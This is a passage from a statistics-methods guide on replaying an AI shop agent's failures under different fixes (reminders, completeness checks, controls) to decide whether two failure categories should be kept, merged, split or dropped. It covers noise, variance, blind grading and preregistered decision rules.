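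Repeats are still useful for measuring noise. Jin and colleagues repeated one spreadsheet comparison with the model's random sampling turned off, and the measured effect of a skill still varied with a standard deviation of 2.26 points. They also proposed counting a change on one task as an improvement only if it exceeds 95% of the differences between identical runs. If identical runs often switch between success and failure, no single replay can meet that threshold. The researchers never set these thresholds for their own tasks, so their counts of improved failures include some that improved by luck. The shop's developers can't rule out luck for any single failure either, so they compare rates against the two control conditions.

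Failures from the same task also resemble each other. If each task has m failures and their results correlate at r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With two failures per task and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.2. If the 200 failures in a category came from 20 tasks, the factor would be 2.8, and they would give about as much information as 71 independent failures.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) was planned without this correction. Based on a pilot, the researchers planned 72 pairs of runs per model, two for each of 36 tasks. When they later treated the task as the unit of analysis, their planned power no longer applied. The smallest difference in correctness they could reliably detect ranged from 3 to 21 points, depending on the model.

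### Running and grading the replays

The developers fix the exact version of each model, as the guidelines for randomised trials advise, but a provider may still withdraw a version halfway through the study. They replay each failure under all four conditions on the same day, in random order, so that a change of model affects every condition alike. If they finished all the reminders before starting the completeness checks, a change of model between the two would look like a difference between the fixes. If a model does change, they analyse the failures from before and after the change separately, then combine the two estimates.

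Tool results can also change between runs. In one replay in *Repair or Resample?*, a Wikipedia request that had succeeded in the original run failed because too many requests had been made. The shop's developers avoid such changes by running the tools on a saved copy of the database.

Some replays will produce no valid result, so the plan needs a rule for handling them. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one of the 15 planned conditions produced no valid result in five attempts. Before the last attempt, the researchers committed to recording the result as missing if the attempt was unsuccessful, and they did so instead of estimating a value. The loss removed their largest test program from every paired comparison. The shop's developers decide to exclude any failure with a missing replay from the main comparison. They also report how many replays produced no valid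 result under each condition, because a fix that often crashes the agent could otherwise look better than it is.

A program can check the database, but a person has to judge whether the agent's message to the customer is acceptable. The grader reads the cases in random order and sees the customer's request and the final message, but not the trace, the category or the fix. Phrases such as "as you reminded me" can reveal the fix, so the developers remove them. They then ask the grader to guess which fix each message came from. If the guesses are better than chance, the grader is not fully blind.

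LLM graders need a further check because irrelevant labels may influence them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by adding remarks about who wrote a response or when it was written. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five LLM judges the same material without labels, with true, swapped or placebo labels, and with the labels revealed afterwards. The developers can borrow this design by having the LLM grade 50 messages three times (with no label, the correct category and a wrong category) to check that its verdicts do not depend on the label.

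### Analysing the results

Suppose the replays give these results, with 200 failures in each row:

| | Reminder | Completeness check | Neutral message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten condition | 76 (38%) | 44 (22%) | 41 (20.5%) | 39 (19.5%) |
| Partial result | 44 (22%) | 76 (38%) | 38 (19%) | 42 (21%) |

The interaction is 32 points. To estimate its uncertainty, the developers resample the tasks with replacement several thousand times, keeping all the failures and replays from each task drawn, and recalculate the interaction each time. With the correlations assumed above, the 95% interval would be about 20 to 44 points. Each fix leads by 16 points in its own category, with an interval of about 8 to 24.

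Drawing whole tasks matters because common shortcuts make results look more precise than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also resamples whole questions, and it cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

The mismatched fixes repaired 22% of failures, and the neutral message repaired about 20%. Label errors could explain the gap. If 10% of the failures in each category really belong to the other, the "mismatched" fix is the right one for that 10%.

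The developers still have to deal with severity. The reminder might work best on mild failures and the check on severe ones, and forgotten conditions might simply be milder. A regression can separate these explanations:

log-odds of repair = fix + severity + fix × severity + category + fix × category + task

The fix × category term measures how much the better fix depends on category among equally severe failures. If it falls to about zero, the severity scale is enough to choose between the fixes. The developers then repeat the analysis, replacing severity with whether there was an error message. The task term accounts for some tasks being easier than others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a similar regression to compare several language models on the same questions, with a random term for each question or group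 of questions.

Percentages can also create an interaction when success rates are close to 100%. Suppose the reminder repairs 95% of failures in one category and 60% in the other, while the check repairs 90% and 40%. The reminder leads by 5 points in the first category and 20 in the second, but its odds of repair are about double the check's in both. The smaller lead may only be due to the check's 90% leaving little room for improvement. This cannot explain the shop's results, because a limit on success rates does not reverse which fix works better.

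Strict scoring can create a lower limit in the same way. On SQuAD, Jin and colleagues measured a 44.3-point gain from richer harnesses, but the gain fell to 2.1 points when they gave credit for any response that contained the right answer. The shop's developers therefore decide in advance that a correct refund with a badly formatted note counts as a repair.

Two categories and two fixes give a single main test, but a taxonomy with six categories has 15 pairs to compare. If none of the pairs differed, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 54% of the time. Holm's method, which *evalci* provides, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction has to cover every pair the developers tested.

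### Predicting repairs with and without the labels

A real interaction may still be of little use if simpler facts about a failure predict the right fix as well as its category does. To find out, the developers fit two statistical models on half of the test tasks, use them to predict the replay outcomes for the other half, then swap the halves. The basic model uses the fix, the severity, the type of request, the length of the trace and whether the trace contains an error message. The extended model adds the category.

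They compare the models by log loss. If a model gave probability p to what happened, its loss on that case is −ln(p), so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Suppose none of the basic facts helps with prediction. The basic model then gives both fixes a 30% chance of working on every failure, and its average loss is 0.611. The extended model gives the matched fix 38% and the mismatched fix 22%, and its average loss is 0.595. Using the labels to choose the fix would raise the repair rate from 30% to 38%, even though the average loss falls only slightly.

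The AUROC can look equally unimpressive. In this example, it would rise from 0.5 to only about 0.60.

Adding Jin and colleagues' labels did not clearly improve the AUROC, but it reduced log loss by 0.0096 (95% interval 0.0020 to 0.0170). It also raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out the cases that improve, by 7 points. A team that chose its measure after seeing these results could report either a success or a failure, so the choice belongs in the registered plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* notes that researchers can register data splits, measures and decision thresholds for prediction just as they can for significance tests.

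### The decision rule

The developers agree on these rules before the first replay:

| Decision | Result required |
|---|---|
| Keep both categories | The 95% interval for the measured interaction lies above 8 points, each fix clearly leads in its own category, and the labels improve prediction |
| Merge them | The 90% interval lies between −8 and 8 points, and the two short tests do not separate the categories either |
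| Split one | A subgroup named in the plan responds best to a different fix, and does so again in new failures |
| Drop one | Raters agree on it at a kappa below 0.4, or simpler facts predict repairs as well without it |
| Postpone the decision | Any other result |

The limit is 8 points because the raters' errors shrink a true interaction of 10 points to about 8. Other teams may need different limits. For example, a team that can label failures cheaply might keep categories that provide a smaller gain.

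In the example, the interval of 20 to 44 points and the two leads meet the first two conditions for keeping the categories. The developers keep both categories if the labels still improve prediction after the model accounts for severity and error messages. This decision concerns the choice between these two fixes, and a new fix that repaired both kinds of failure equally well could make the distinction unnecessary.

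Merging two categories requires more data than keeping them separate, because the developers have to rule out an interaction large enough to matter. With 200 failures per category, the 90% interval extends more than 9 points in each direction, so it can't fit between −8 and 8. They would need about 900 failures per category to have an 80% chance of justifying a merger when the true interaction is zero. A result of "no significant difference" in a small study is therefore a poor reason to merge two categories.

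The developers may also notice a pattern they did not plan to look for. For instance, the reminder might repair most of the forgotten conditions that came from the customer's request but few of those that came from the shop's policy. This would be a good reason to consider splitting the category, but because they found the pattern by looking at the results, they would have to test it on failures from August.

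### A cheaper version

A small team can begin with four checks that Beesetty recommends, none of which needs replays. The team counts how often categories occur together, changes the order in which a classifier tests them, compares raters on a shared independent sample, and reads the cases where raters disagree in a consistent direction. If a category fails these checks, it is better to repair its definition before running experiments.

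The team can then replay 50 failures from each category, each from a different task and all from the same model, once with the reminder, once with the completeness check and once with no message. This takes 300 replays. The study has about an 85% chance of detecting a true interaction of 40 points if the raters are right 90% of the time and the outcomes of the two fixes correlate at 0.3.

Leaving out the neutral message does not bias the estimated interaction if any benefit from the interruption itself is equal in both categories, because it then cancels out. But without that message, the team cannot tell whether a fix works because of its content. The team also has only about a 30% chance of showing that each fix works best in its own category, and it cannot justify merging the categories. The sample is too small for a useful test of prediction, and the result may not hold for another model.

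A team without replay software can rerun each task from the start, but it should still include reruns with nothing changed, because *Repair or Resample?* found that outcomes often changed by chance.

If the team only wants to choose a configuration for one kind of task, it may not need categories. Jin and colleagues tested both a small model in a richer harness and a stronger model on 20 tasks from each benchmark, and switched the whole benchmark to the stronger model only if it scored higher. This policy averaged 57.4%, compared with 53.5% for always using GPT-5.6-sol, and cost 36% less.
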